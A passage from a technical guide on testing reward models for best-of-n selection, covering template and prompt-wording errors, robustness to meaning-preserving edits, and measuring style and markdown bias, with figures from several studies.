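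The wrong template lowered the average score by almost a point, but agreement changed by only one or two points. Scores fell by 0.93 for the better answers and 1.00 for the worse ones, so most of the drop cancelled out when the two were compared. The change in agreement is about as large as the variation between batch sizes, so this example does not show that the wrong template made the ranking worse.

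A few checks on the stored candidates catch most of these faults.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Missing, doubled or unexpected markers | Turn the token numbers back into text and read a few inputs, including the longest |
| Lost end token | Compare the last unpadded token with the one in the developer's own example |
| Batch or padding error | Score an answer alone, then in five copies, then beside a much longer answer |
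| Answers attached to the wrong questions | Compare each answer's score under its own question with its scores under several others |
| Wrong output or reversed sign | Reproduce a published benchmark result |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran versions of the last two checks. Their six main models scored an answer higher with its own question than with any of four random ones in 88 to 99 percent of cases, where chance would give 20 percent. In twelve comparisons, their benchmark scores were within one point of the published results. They also confirmed that their longest input, 3,746 tokens, was under the 4,096-token limit.

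### When the wording poses a different task

The wording of the user's turn can also cause agreement below 50 percent. Ghazaryan and Dönmez turned existing tests of social and moral judgment into pairs of answers and scored them with 27 reward models, five of which they studied in depth. One test contains short first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The user's turn always asked the same question, whether the following action was morally acceptable, and the account appeared as the assistant's reply.

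With this template, INF-ORM-70B scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4 percent of properly matched pairs, although it ranked highest of the five models on RewardBench. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the user's turn to a request to describe a morally acceptable action, the model's accuracy on the same pairs rose to 99.6 percent.

Accuracy was more than ten points below 50 percent, whereas random noise would have pulled it towards 50. The original template set the wrong task. A reward model scores how well a reply serves the user's turn, and an account of someone's behaviour does not answer a yes-or-no question, whether the behaviour is good or bad. The score then depends on whatever else distinguishes the two accounts. Under the new wording, only the acceptable account is what the user asked for.

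The test's second flaw was that it paired unrelated texts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez formed pairs from neighbouring items with opposite labels, but the long items were independent Reddit posts with no natural partner, so 806 of the 1,560 pairs in the normal version of the test joined unrelated texts. Repairing the pairs and the wording separately shows how much each flaw contributed.

| Model | Original pairs | Matched pairs | Matched pairs, new wording |
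|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54.3% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 55.7% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 61.3% | 67.5% | 97.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 76.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

Better pairs helped two models and hurt INF-ORM-70B, whereas the new wording brought all five above 95 percent and erased the differences between them. Someone choosing a reward model from the first column would have thought InternLM2-7B was by far the best at judging everyday morality, when its real advantage was in handling an odd prompt.

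The new wording did not help with the unpaired Reddit posts. Accuracy stayed close to chance under both templates, so the models probably could not judge these posts in the first place. Another test, which asked which of two situations is more pleasant, had the same problem with its yes-or-no question. The five models' scores on it rose from between 41.7 and 58.5 percent to between 69.3 and 78.7 percent, still well short of the near-perfect scores on the moral pairs.

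Tests of social bias have no correct answer, so although rewording the prompt changed many choices, it did not make them more or less accurate. StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, gives a sentence of context and asks which of several sentences should follow it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the context alone, then added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence. This changed 13 to 23 percent of the choices between a stereotype and its opposite, depending on the model. These changes often did not show in the averages. Skywork-8B chose the anti-stereotype in 49.1 percent of pairs without the instruction and 48.9 percent with it, although at least 13 percent of its choices had changed.

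Rescoring identical inputs with a different batch size again shows how much of this could be numerical noise. On StereoSet, it changed only 0.2 to 4.3 percent of choices, so most of the flips there came from the instruction. On WinoGender, where the two options differ only in a pronoun, the instruction changed 9 to 32 percent of choices, but batch size alone changed 2 to 20 percent. Much of the apparent template effect there may be noise between nearly equal scores.

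One of the study's findings depends on the template. Without the instruction, InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez interpreted this as the model ignoring context to avoid stereotypes, and warned that such a model would rank relevant answers too low in best-of-n. With the instruction, the figure fell to about 13 percent, in line with the other four models. The warning may still apply to prompts that contain no clear request, but an ordinary chat prompt is closer to the instructed version.

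Best-of-n experiments involve a similar choice whenever the generation template contains format instructions. If the policy had to answer the candle wax question in JSON, the scoring template can include that instruction or leave it out. The reward model may score JSON answers lower if the instruction is missing, because JSON is an odd reply to a household question, and may favour the candidates that follow the format most closely if it is included. If a comparison of JSON with free text changes both the candidates and the question in the scoring template, it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Scoring each pool with and without the instruction can separate them.

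Ordinary paraphrasing of a prompt changes scores much less than changing its task does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model reword each prompt three times, and a second model judged that 90 percent of the rewordings preserved the task. Across their six main models, rewording moved scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 when the prompt was replaced with a random wrong one.

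Even so, a shift of that size could change which sample the model selects. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the average shift was 0.18 standard deviations, and about half of the variance in its scores was between prompts. If the scores of 16 candidates for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the top two differ on average by about 0.33 standard deviations on the same scale. Paraphrasing would therefore change many selections if it shifted each candidate's score independently, but none if it shifted all the scores equally. The study reports the size of the shifts but not how often the top answer changed.

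### Scoring without the question

Some pipelines omit the question from the reward model's input or attach the wrong one. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested both errors in best-of-n selection on mathematics problems, either removing the question or replacing it with another from the data. The policy always saw the right question. The table gives the gain over a single answer in percentage points, averaged over four sets of problems.

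| Policy and reward model | n | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B | 16 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B outcome model | 8 | 10.3 | 7.3 | −0.9 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B process model | 8 | 8.2 | 6.3 | −1.6 |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor, which is true for the Qwen policy. That policy already solved most of the easier problems, so selection could improve its results only a little, and some of the differences are probably noise. On one of the four sets, the smaller Skywork model did slightly better without the question at every n. For the Llama policy, where selection helped considerably, removing the question reduced the gain by roughly a quarter. Some of that loss may come from the altered template, as in the experiment by Gui and colleagues,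 where keeping the chat roles in place largely eliminated the drop.

Giving the reward model the wrong question hurt selection far more than leaving the question out. With the Llama policy, the wrong question made best-of-8 worse than a single answer. A bug that shifts the list of questions by one place relative to the answers would have this effect, and the scores would still look normal.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on internal consistency rather than on whether they solve the problem. The results for missing questions only partly support this, since a written solution to a mathematics problem usually repeats the quantities it needs. But they also found that changing the numbers in the question altered scores more than removing the question did. A solution that was right for the old numbers is generally wrong for the new ones, so a reward model that checked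 solutions against questions would produce the same result.

The question matters much more for general requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and rescored answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings. With the real prompts, an answer rated one standard deviation more helpful than others to the same prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With the fixed instruction, the figure ranged from −0.19 to 0.21. It was negative for three of the six models, which tended to score less helpful answers slightly higher. A pipeline that drops the question might therefore pass a test on mathematics but fail on ordinary chat.

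Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, also depend on the delimiter that marks where a step ends. Xu and colleagues used the final step's score as the score of the whole solution and kept the definition of a step fixed, so their results don't show how much the delimiter matters. If a line break ends a step, for example, a solution written as a single line of JSON has one step, while the same solution in a markdown list has many. Counting the steps in each candidate before scoring would reveal this mismatch.

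### Templates for generative reward models

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. Its scoring template specifies the judging criteria and the format of the reply, and the experimenter also needs a rule for converting the reply into a number.

The choice of template can improve the reported results. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 3,740 answers to hard mathematics problems, half of them correct. For the generative models, it tried various prompt templates and reported the best accuracy. Models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict scored at least 73.7 percent, while general chat models that didn't reason at length scored at most 69.1 percent.

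Choosing the best template on the test data slightly inflates every generative model's measured accuracy. With 3,740 answers, the standard error of an accuracy near 70 percent is about 0.75 points. If four templates were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, which is too little to explain the gap between the two groups. The larger problem is that a user with an untested template may get less than the published figure. The scalar reward models had a similar advantage, since Zhou and colleagues chose the cut-off score that separated correct from incorrect answers on the same data, though best-of-n does not use this cut-off.

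The rule for extracting a score from the model's output can matter as much as the template's wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate the helpfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The most probable rating was 5 for 55 to 77 percent of answers, so selecting by that rating would leave many prompts with several tied winners. They averaged the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which separates answers that would both get a 5. A template with only a yes-or-no question about correctness also leaves many ties.

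Closed models may not provide token probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled ratings per answer, but answers to the same prompt still tied in 36 percent of pairs for Sonnet and 27 percent for Haiku. With the same ratings, Sonnet's accuracy on HelpSteer was 48.1 percent when ties counted as errors and 75.0 percent when they were excluded.

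### Selecting across prompts

Unlike best-of-n, filtering training data across prompts is sensitive to score offsets shared by all the answers to a prompt. One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score, so that every prompt has an average of zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each.

For each prompt, they generated twelve other answers, scored them with the same reward model, and subtracted the average of those twelve scores from the score of each of the four rated answers. They then kept the 454 answers with the highest adjusted scores, or 30 percent of the total. The subtraction didn't change the order of answers within each prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the kept answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

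The change in quality equals the share of answers exchanged multiplied by the difference in quality between those that enter and those that leave. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, subtraction replaced half of the kept answers. The newcomers had an average rating of 2.65 and the answers they replaced had 3.31:

0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Random selection would have averaged 2.83, and selection by the original scores averaged 3.27. Subtracting the averages therefore removed about three quarters of this reward model's gain over random selection. For the least affected model, it removed about one seventh.

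Subtraction failed because the averages carried useful information. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the reward models' scores partly reflected this. Across prompts, the correlation between a model's average score and the average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58. When the fixed instruction replaced the prompts, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, although scores still clustered by prompt. Much of the useful information therefore came from reading the prompt and answer together.

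The same remedy also made all six models follow instructions less well on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable requirements. It lowered the quality of news summaries for five of the six, though not always by a clear margin. The size of the loss on HelpSteer depended on which language models wrote the reference answers. This is good evidence against subtracting prompt averages by default, but the loss would be smaller on a dataset whose prompts all had equally good answers.

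A reward model that ranks answers better within each prompt can still be worse for filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without a loss term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. Within prompts, the model without the term ordered 76.1 percent of pairs correctly, against 75.3 percent for the model with it. But in selection across prompts, the model with the term chose answers rated 0.12 points higher, and it did better with all five random seeds.

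Fixed score thresholds are unreliable for the same reason. For five of the six released models, a threshold that kept 30 percent of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2, a related dataset. Changing the scoring template can have a similar effect if it shifts the average score as much as the wrong chat template did for the cost model.

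## Testing whether the ranking survives edits that keep the meaning

Even when the scoring template is fixed, scores can depend on how the answers express their content. The basic test uses pairs of answers where the better one is already known. The experimenter makes the same meaning-preserving edit to both answers, such as adding spaces around every punctuation mark, and scores them again. The better answer should still score higher.

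The result includes both the change in accuracy and the share of rankings that flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in accuracy. Suppose an edit turns 80 correct rankings out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 60 wrong rankings into correct ones. Accuracy falls by (80 − 60)/1,000, or 2 points, but the share of flipped rankings is (80 + 60)/1,000, or 14 percent. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an open library of 68 such edits, reports a similar case with language models answering multiple-choice science questions. Swapping in easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

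### Why the ranking is a fairer test than the score

Few edits leave an answer exactly as good as before. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks. This doesn't change the meaning, but it looks odd, so a slightly lower score may be fair. If both answers in a comparison are wrapped in quotation marks, they look equally odd and their ranking should not change.

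*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts a flip as a fault only if people would still rank the edited pair the same way. Some of the paper's edits may not meet this condition. For example, one adds a warning of possible harm to the better answer and an assurance of safety to the worse one, which could reasonably change a reader's mind. The paper's paraphrases come from a search in which GPT-4o rewrites the words that most affect the score until the ranking flips, so they show that a paraphrase can flip the ranking, but not how often an ordinary one does.

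Edits to the question need the same check, because a new wording can set the reward model a different task.

### Twenty-eight edits and ten reward models

Wu and colleagues edited RewardBench's answer pairs in 28 ways. Nine edits use fixed templates, ten imitate natural noise such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and nine target particular kinds of task, including code and mathematics. They tested ten of the benchmark's top models from December 2024: seven that output a score and three generative ones that choose between two answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the models that did best and worst under seven of the edits.

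| Edit | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of question and answer | +4 | −2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −1 | −2 |
| One word deleted from question and answer | +1 | −4 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | +6 | −17 |
| Minified code (short variable names, no spare spaces) | +3 | −18 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | +22 | −20 |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | −35 | −86 |

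Quotation marks and spacing had very little effect. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had the worst results for typos, minified code and "# bad" in both programs, and no other model lost more than 9 points on any of the three. QRM-Llama3.1-8B had the largest gains. It ranked only 70 percent of the code pairs correctly before the edits and 91 percent with "# bad" in both programs. A gain that large is also a sign of instability, because at least a fifth of the rankings changed even though the code stayed the same.

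Paraphrasing did more damage than changing punctuation. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 lost 16 points and internlm2-20b-reward lost 8. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand, so some of the loss may come from changes in meaning.

In the last two rows of the table, the edit differs between the two answers. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, for example, ranked 96 percent of the original code pairs correctly and 90 percent with "# bad" in both programs, but only 10 percent when the correct program had "# bad" and the wrong one had "# good". A penalty that both answers share cancels out, as the first section explained for c(x).

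This cancellation also limits the test. A reward model that gave every answer in quotation marks the same large bonus would pass the quotation-mark test perfectly. It could still select a poor answer from a real pool because it was the only one in quotation marks.

Edits also changed which reward model looked best. The most accurate of the seven scoring models lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. Some of those changes may mean little, because three of the seven had the same accuracy, 92 percent after rounding, on the pairs used for the quotation-mark test. But the changes make a small lead on RewardBench a weak reason to choose one reward model over another.

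Some reward models are much less sensitive. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, rephrased mathematics solutions and varied their wordiness, then rescored them with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, moved by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. But a shift of 0.05 could still change which solution is selected when several score close to 1.

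### The answer marker in the mathematics pairs

Every correct answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs gave its result in a LaTeX \boxed{} command, and every wrong answer gave it under a "# Answer" header. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly from the format alone. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the rest of each solution unchanged. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent.

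Other models relied on the marker less. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from 98 to 91 percent, and internlm2-20b-reward went from 94 to 95 percent.

The 73 percent accuracy after the swap probably understates how well the Skywork model judges mathematics. Let g be how much higher the correct solution scores because of its content, and let b be the bonus for a box. The correct solution leads by g + b in the original pair and by g − b after the swap. If both solutions used the same format, it would lead by g. In this simple model, accuracy on pairs with matching formats would fall between 73 and 95 percent. Putting both solutions in the same format would measure this accuracy directly.

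The artefact arises because the correct and wrong answers came from different sources. *RewardBench* (2024) paired human-written reference solutions with wrong ones from a fine-tuned GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) notes that the human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones, so matching the markers would still leave length and detail as clues. *RM-Bench* (2024) avoids the problem by sampling both answers from GPT-4o and checking them against the known result. Its correct mathematics answers average 319 tokens and its wrong ones 321.

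In best-of-n, all the candidates come from one policy, so a box is unlikely to separate correct answers from incorrect ones this cleanly. It can still determine which candidate is selected when only some of them have one.

### Penalising score differences between paraphrases

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to its training loss. Each training example has a prompt x, an answer y and a human rating s, and a language model supplies a paraphrase ỹ of the answer. Training minimises the average of

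(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the two wordings, and is weighted by α, set to 10. If an answer with a rating of 4 scores 3.8 and its paraphrase scores 3.4, the loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.16 = 1.64. If both score 3.6, the loss falls to 0.16, even though the original's score is further from its rating.

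The table compares this model with one trained on the same ratings without the penalty. Accuracy on edited pairs is an average over the edits.

| RewardBench subset | Standard: original, edited | With penalty: original, edited | Drop: standard, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% | 15.3, 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% | 16.6, 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% | 9.2, 5.8 |
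| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% | 20.7, 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, where the answers in each pair differ subtly, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy nearly in half. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the edited pairs rose by 3.6. On Safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after the edits. The size of the drop can therefore mislead, so a report should give both accuracies.

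Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same ratings helped less, reducing the Chat Hard drop only to 12.9 points. The penalty reduced the average Chat Hard drop for edits other than paraphrasing from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop for paraphrasing hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4.

The penalty also seems to help best-of-n. In two of their three alignment tests, which used different sets of prompts, Wu and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt and had each reward model select one. In the third, they trained the policy on answers selected this way. A language model judge preferred the penalised model's output in up to 59 percent of comparisons. When they kept only best-of-64 pairs of nearly equal length, the penalised model won 57 to 58 percent of them. These checks used only 100 to 250 comparisons each, so their standard errors are roughly 3 to 5 points. The same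 Llama model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the results, which may have favoured the penalised model.

### Crome: training on quality changes and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argue that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality. Their method, Crome, adds two other kinds of training pair. For the first, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. For the second, two answers appear under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and the label is a tie. If their scores differ by Δ, the loss for the tie is

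−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the reward difference Δ is 0, and rises to 1.13 when Δ = 2. Training on ties therefore discourages the reward model from rewarding style when the content is irrelevant, without anyone having to list the stylistic features in advance.

For a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, Crome raised average RewardBench accuracy from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 82.5 percent. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome did not reduce overall accuracy on the original examples, although the two studies used different training data and base models.

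Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt 23 of the reWordBench edits, and Crome did better than RRM on 21 of them. The edits lowered Crome's accuracy by 19.8 percent of its starting value and RRM's by 21.5 percent. This difference is small, so most of Crome's advantage on edited pairs came from ranking answers better in general.

The best-of-n results show a similar advantage at every n. GPT-4 judged the answers selected by Crome and by a standard reward model on 2,985 prompts.

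| n | Crome wins | Standard model wins | Ties | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's lead in percentage points grows with n because ties become rarer. The two reward models probably tie less often because they select the same answer less often from a larger pool. When their picks differed in quality, Crome's was better about two times in three at every n.

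Paraphrases were still useful as ties. Every kind of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried, paraphrases included, improved on training without any.

### Reward Auditor: testing for a loss of confidence

An edit can remove most of the better answer's lead without changing the ranking. If the lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins falls from 0.88 to 0.55, but accuracy stays the same. *Reward Auditor*, a framework by Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026, first released in December 2025), tests for this loss of confidence.

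For each pair i, dᵢ is the probability before the edit minus the probability after it. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. A sign-flip test checks whether chance could explain the mean. It flips the sign of each dᵢ at random and recalculates the test statistic, B times. If c of the random results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The results are also corrected for multiple testing, since ten edits on 26 models would otherwise produce some false alarms.

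Zang and colleagues applied five edits to prompts and five to answers, and report that 21 of the 26 reward models failed on both kinds of edit. In their table for the 129 chat pairs in RM-Bench, however, only 15 models had a significant loss on both kinds, and 22 had a significant loss on at least one. Quotation marks and similar emphasis caused a significant loss in only two models and spaced punctuation in three, in line with reWordBench. Synonyms caused one in 20 models and translation into another language in 22. The edits affected the models less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

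These losses do not directly measure how many rankings flip. A tiny but uniform fall in confidence can give a large effect size without changing any ranking, and large changes in both directions can average out to zero while flipping many rankings. Lower confidence may also be reasonable after an edit such as translation, if the user asked in English and both answers are now harder to use.

To test whether the risk score predicts practical effects, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low scores and five with high ones. They used each model to train one policy on clean data and another on edited data, and had GPT-5 compare the two policies. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the win rate of the policy trained on edited data was −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes this correlation stronger than it would be across all 26. Because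 the experiment used reinforcement learning, it does not show how often an edit would change a best-of-n pick.

### Measuring flips on a candidate pool

Pair accuracy is a poor guide to selection because selection depends on the few highest scores. Suppose an edit adds independent normal noise to each candidate's score, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the scores within a prompt. This would reverse the order of about 9 percent of randomly chosen pairs. With 16 candidates per prompt, the runner-up alone would overtake the winner on about 21 percent of prompts, because the top two scores are usually close.

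Best-of-n selection fails if the reward model scores even one other candidate above the best one, so *RMGAP* (2026) reports best-of-n accuracy separately from pair accuracy. It also measures consistency across paraphrases, because a model can select the best answer and still rank the answers differently when the wording changes.

The RewardMATH benchmark has one correct and nine wrong solutions per problem. *AceMath* reports that most reward models score about 30 percent or lower on it, compared with over 95 percent on the RewardBench pairs. Part of the difference comes from having to win nine comparisons instead of one. If a model had an 87.5 percent chance of winning each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would win all nine about 30 percent of the time.

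Rank correlation across the whole pool can also stay high when the selected solution changes. Xu and colleagues rescored pools of 4 to 32 solutions after changing the input, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings. When they removed the question, the correlation rose with the size of the pool, which they interpreted as greater consistency. But an edit that swaps only the top two solutions changes the selection in a pool of any size, and the correlation is 0.8 in a pool of four and 0.997 in a pool of 16.

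The experimenter can count flips directly on the stored pools:

1. Fix the tie rule and score the unedited pool twice, with different batch sizes. The share of picks that change is the noise floor.
2. Apply one edit to all n candidates, recording which edited answer came from which original.
3. Check that each edited answer keeps its meaning.
4. Score the edited pool and find the original of the new winner.
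5. Count a flip if it differs from the original winner, and divide the number of flips by the number of prompts.

The third step is harder for a pool of candidates than for a pair. In a test of Tran's library, a language model judged that formatting edits always kept the meaning, but that word-level edits did so only 74 percent of the time. At that rate, if failures are independent, all 16 edited candidates would pass on fewer than 1 percent of prompts. Edits that follow a fixed rule, such as spacing punctuation, are therefore easier to use. For paraphrases, the experimenter can rewrite each failed candidate until it passes, or paraphrase only the question, which needs just one check per prompt.

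Estimating a flip rate precisely also requires enough prompts. If the true rate is 30 percent, 500 prompts give a standard error of about 2 points. A 30 percent flip rate would mean little if the noise floor were 25 percent, but a lot if it were 2 percent.

The next step is to measure whether the new picks are worse. The grader should score the original text of both winners, so that the edit cannot affect the grade. Suppose 30 percent of picks flip, and the new pick is worse on 12 percent of prompts, better on 10 percent and equally good on 8 percent. If the grader marks answers only as right or wrong, the edit lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. The sign-flipping test from Reward Auditor also works here, applied to the change in grade on each prompt instead of the change in confidence.

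Because every candidate gets the same edit, this procedure cannot detect a bonus that all the edited answers share. To detect one, the experimenter can edit only a random half of each pool. If the edit has no effect on scores, the edited half should supply the winner on about 50 percent of prompts. A share of 70 percent would show that the edit raises scores enough to change which answers the reward model selects.

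## Measuring and correcting the effect of markdown and other styling

Editing half of each pool shows only whether one particular edit can change the winner. To measure how much the policy's original styling affects selection, the experimenter counts the styling in the selected answers and in the whole pool, then rescores the same content with the styling removed.

### Counting style in the selected answers

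The features to count are bold text, lists, headers, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and emojis. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count double asterisks for bold, double line breaks for paragraphs, and exclamation marks. These counts are inaccurate for code, because Python uses a double asterisk for powers and many languages use an exclamation mark for "not". The experimenter should leave code blocks out of the count.

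A random draw has, on average, the same share of bold answers as the pool, so the pool's share is the baseline. Plotting the share among the selected answers against n shows whether selection raises it. This takes only one stored pool per prompt. Sort its N candidates by score. If n of them are drawn at random, the k-th best is the winner with probability

P(k) = C(N − k, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up P(k) over the candidates that have the feature gives the expected share at that n.

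In the candle wax example, the markdown bonus puts the four answers in the order bulleted, plain, bulleted, plain, from highest score to lowest. The share of bulleted picks rises from 50 percent at n = 1 to 67 percent at n = 2, 75 percent at n = 3 and 100 percent at n = 4. Without the bonus, the order is plain, bulleted, plain, bulleted, and the share falls from 50 percent to 33, 25 and 0 percent over the same values of n.

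Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, plotted such curves for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to general chat prompts. They had deliberately trained one of their reward models to favour bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of that model's picks with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

Very little data was enough to create the bias. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs and deleted those containing bold or lists. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had one of these features and the other was the same answer without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored an answer with the feature above the same answer without it.

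| Biased pairs added | Bold wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row of bold and list results comes from separate models. An addition of 0.7 percent is only about 500 pairs, so a few hundred comparisons in which annotators happened to reward layout could bias a reward model trained on a much larger set.

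The reward model with no added pairs also selected more bold and lists as n grew. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that deleting formatted training data doesn't fully remove the bias. But with 200 test pairs per feature, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so this model's preference for lists was indistinguishable from chance and its preference for bold was only just above chance. The formatted answers may have been better or longer, as in the version of the linear model where style and quality are correlated. The biased model's curve rose more than this model's, and that difference is better evidence of the effect of the bias.

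A small rise can also hide a strong bias, because selection can't change the share on prompts where every candidate has bold text or none does. The curve is more informative if it includes only prompts that have both kinds of candidate, with the number of those prompts given alongside it.

### Rewriting the same content

Counting can't show whether the reward model selected an answer for its bullets or for the advice in them. Rescoring the same content in two formats can. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then produce plain versions by deleting only the markup. They used text patterns to check that each plain version had no markup left, and read 50 random pairs to confirm that the content had not changed. The quantity of interest is the score gap

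Δ(x) = r(x, y_markdown) − r(x, y_plain).

A script can strip the markup from a stored pool of answers without rewording them, as a language model might. Adding markup is harder because someone has to decide which words to bold.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on existing preference models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with the feature won, with each tie counted as half a win.

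| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

Whether styling raises or lowers a response's score depends on the model. GPT-4 Turbo preferred responses with emojis, while FsfairX strongly preferred responses without them. OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training against several other biases. That training weakened the preference for bold text but strengthened the one for lists.

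These percentages don't measure the size of the bonus. A reward model that outputs a decimal number almost never gives two answers the same score, so a bonus of 0.01 for every bold answer would make the bold version win nearly 100 percent of pairs but change very few selections. The experimenter should also report the average Δ divided by the standard deviation of scores within a prompt, which puts the bonus on the same scale as the differences between real candidates.

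The most direct way to measure the effect of markup is to strip it from all n candidates in each pool, score them again, and compare the selection flip rate (how often the selected candidate changes) with the noise floor. If the grader then reads the old and new picks in plain text, any difference in grade comes from content.

### RM-Bench and the hard split

*RM-Bench* turns this kind of rewriting into a standard test. Each prompt has a correct and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark groups by whether style helps or hinders the correct answer.

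| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

One of its examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66, a much larger change than the factual error made.

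In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score of nearly 40 models. Its accuracy was 89.0 percent on easy comparisons, 74.7 percent on normal ones and 46.6 percent on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it scored only 28.4 and 30.7 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so style usually decided its choice. Better results elsewhere, mainly in safety, brought the hard average up to about chance.

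A simple model gives a rough size for the style effect. Suppose that the correct answer's lead from content averages g, that style adds or subtracts b, and that leads vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. Then

easy accuracy = Φ(g + b) and hard accuracy = Φ(g − b),

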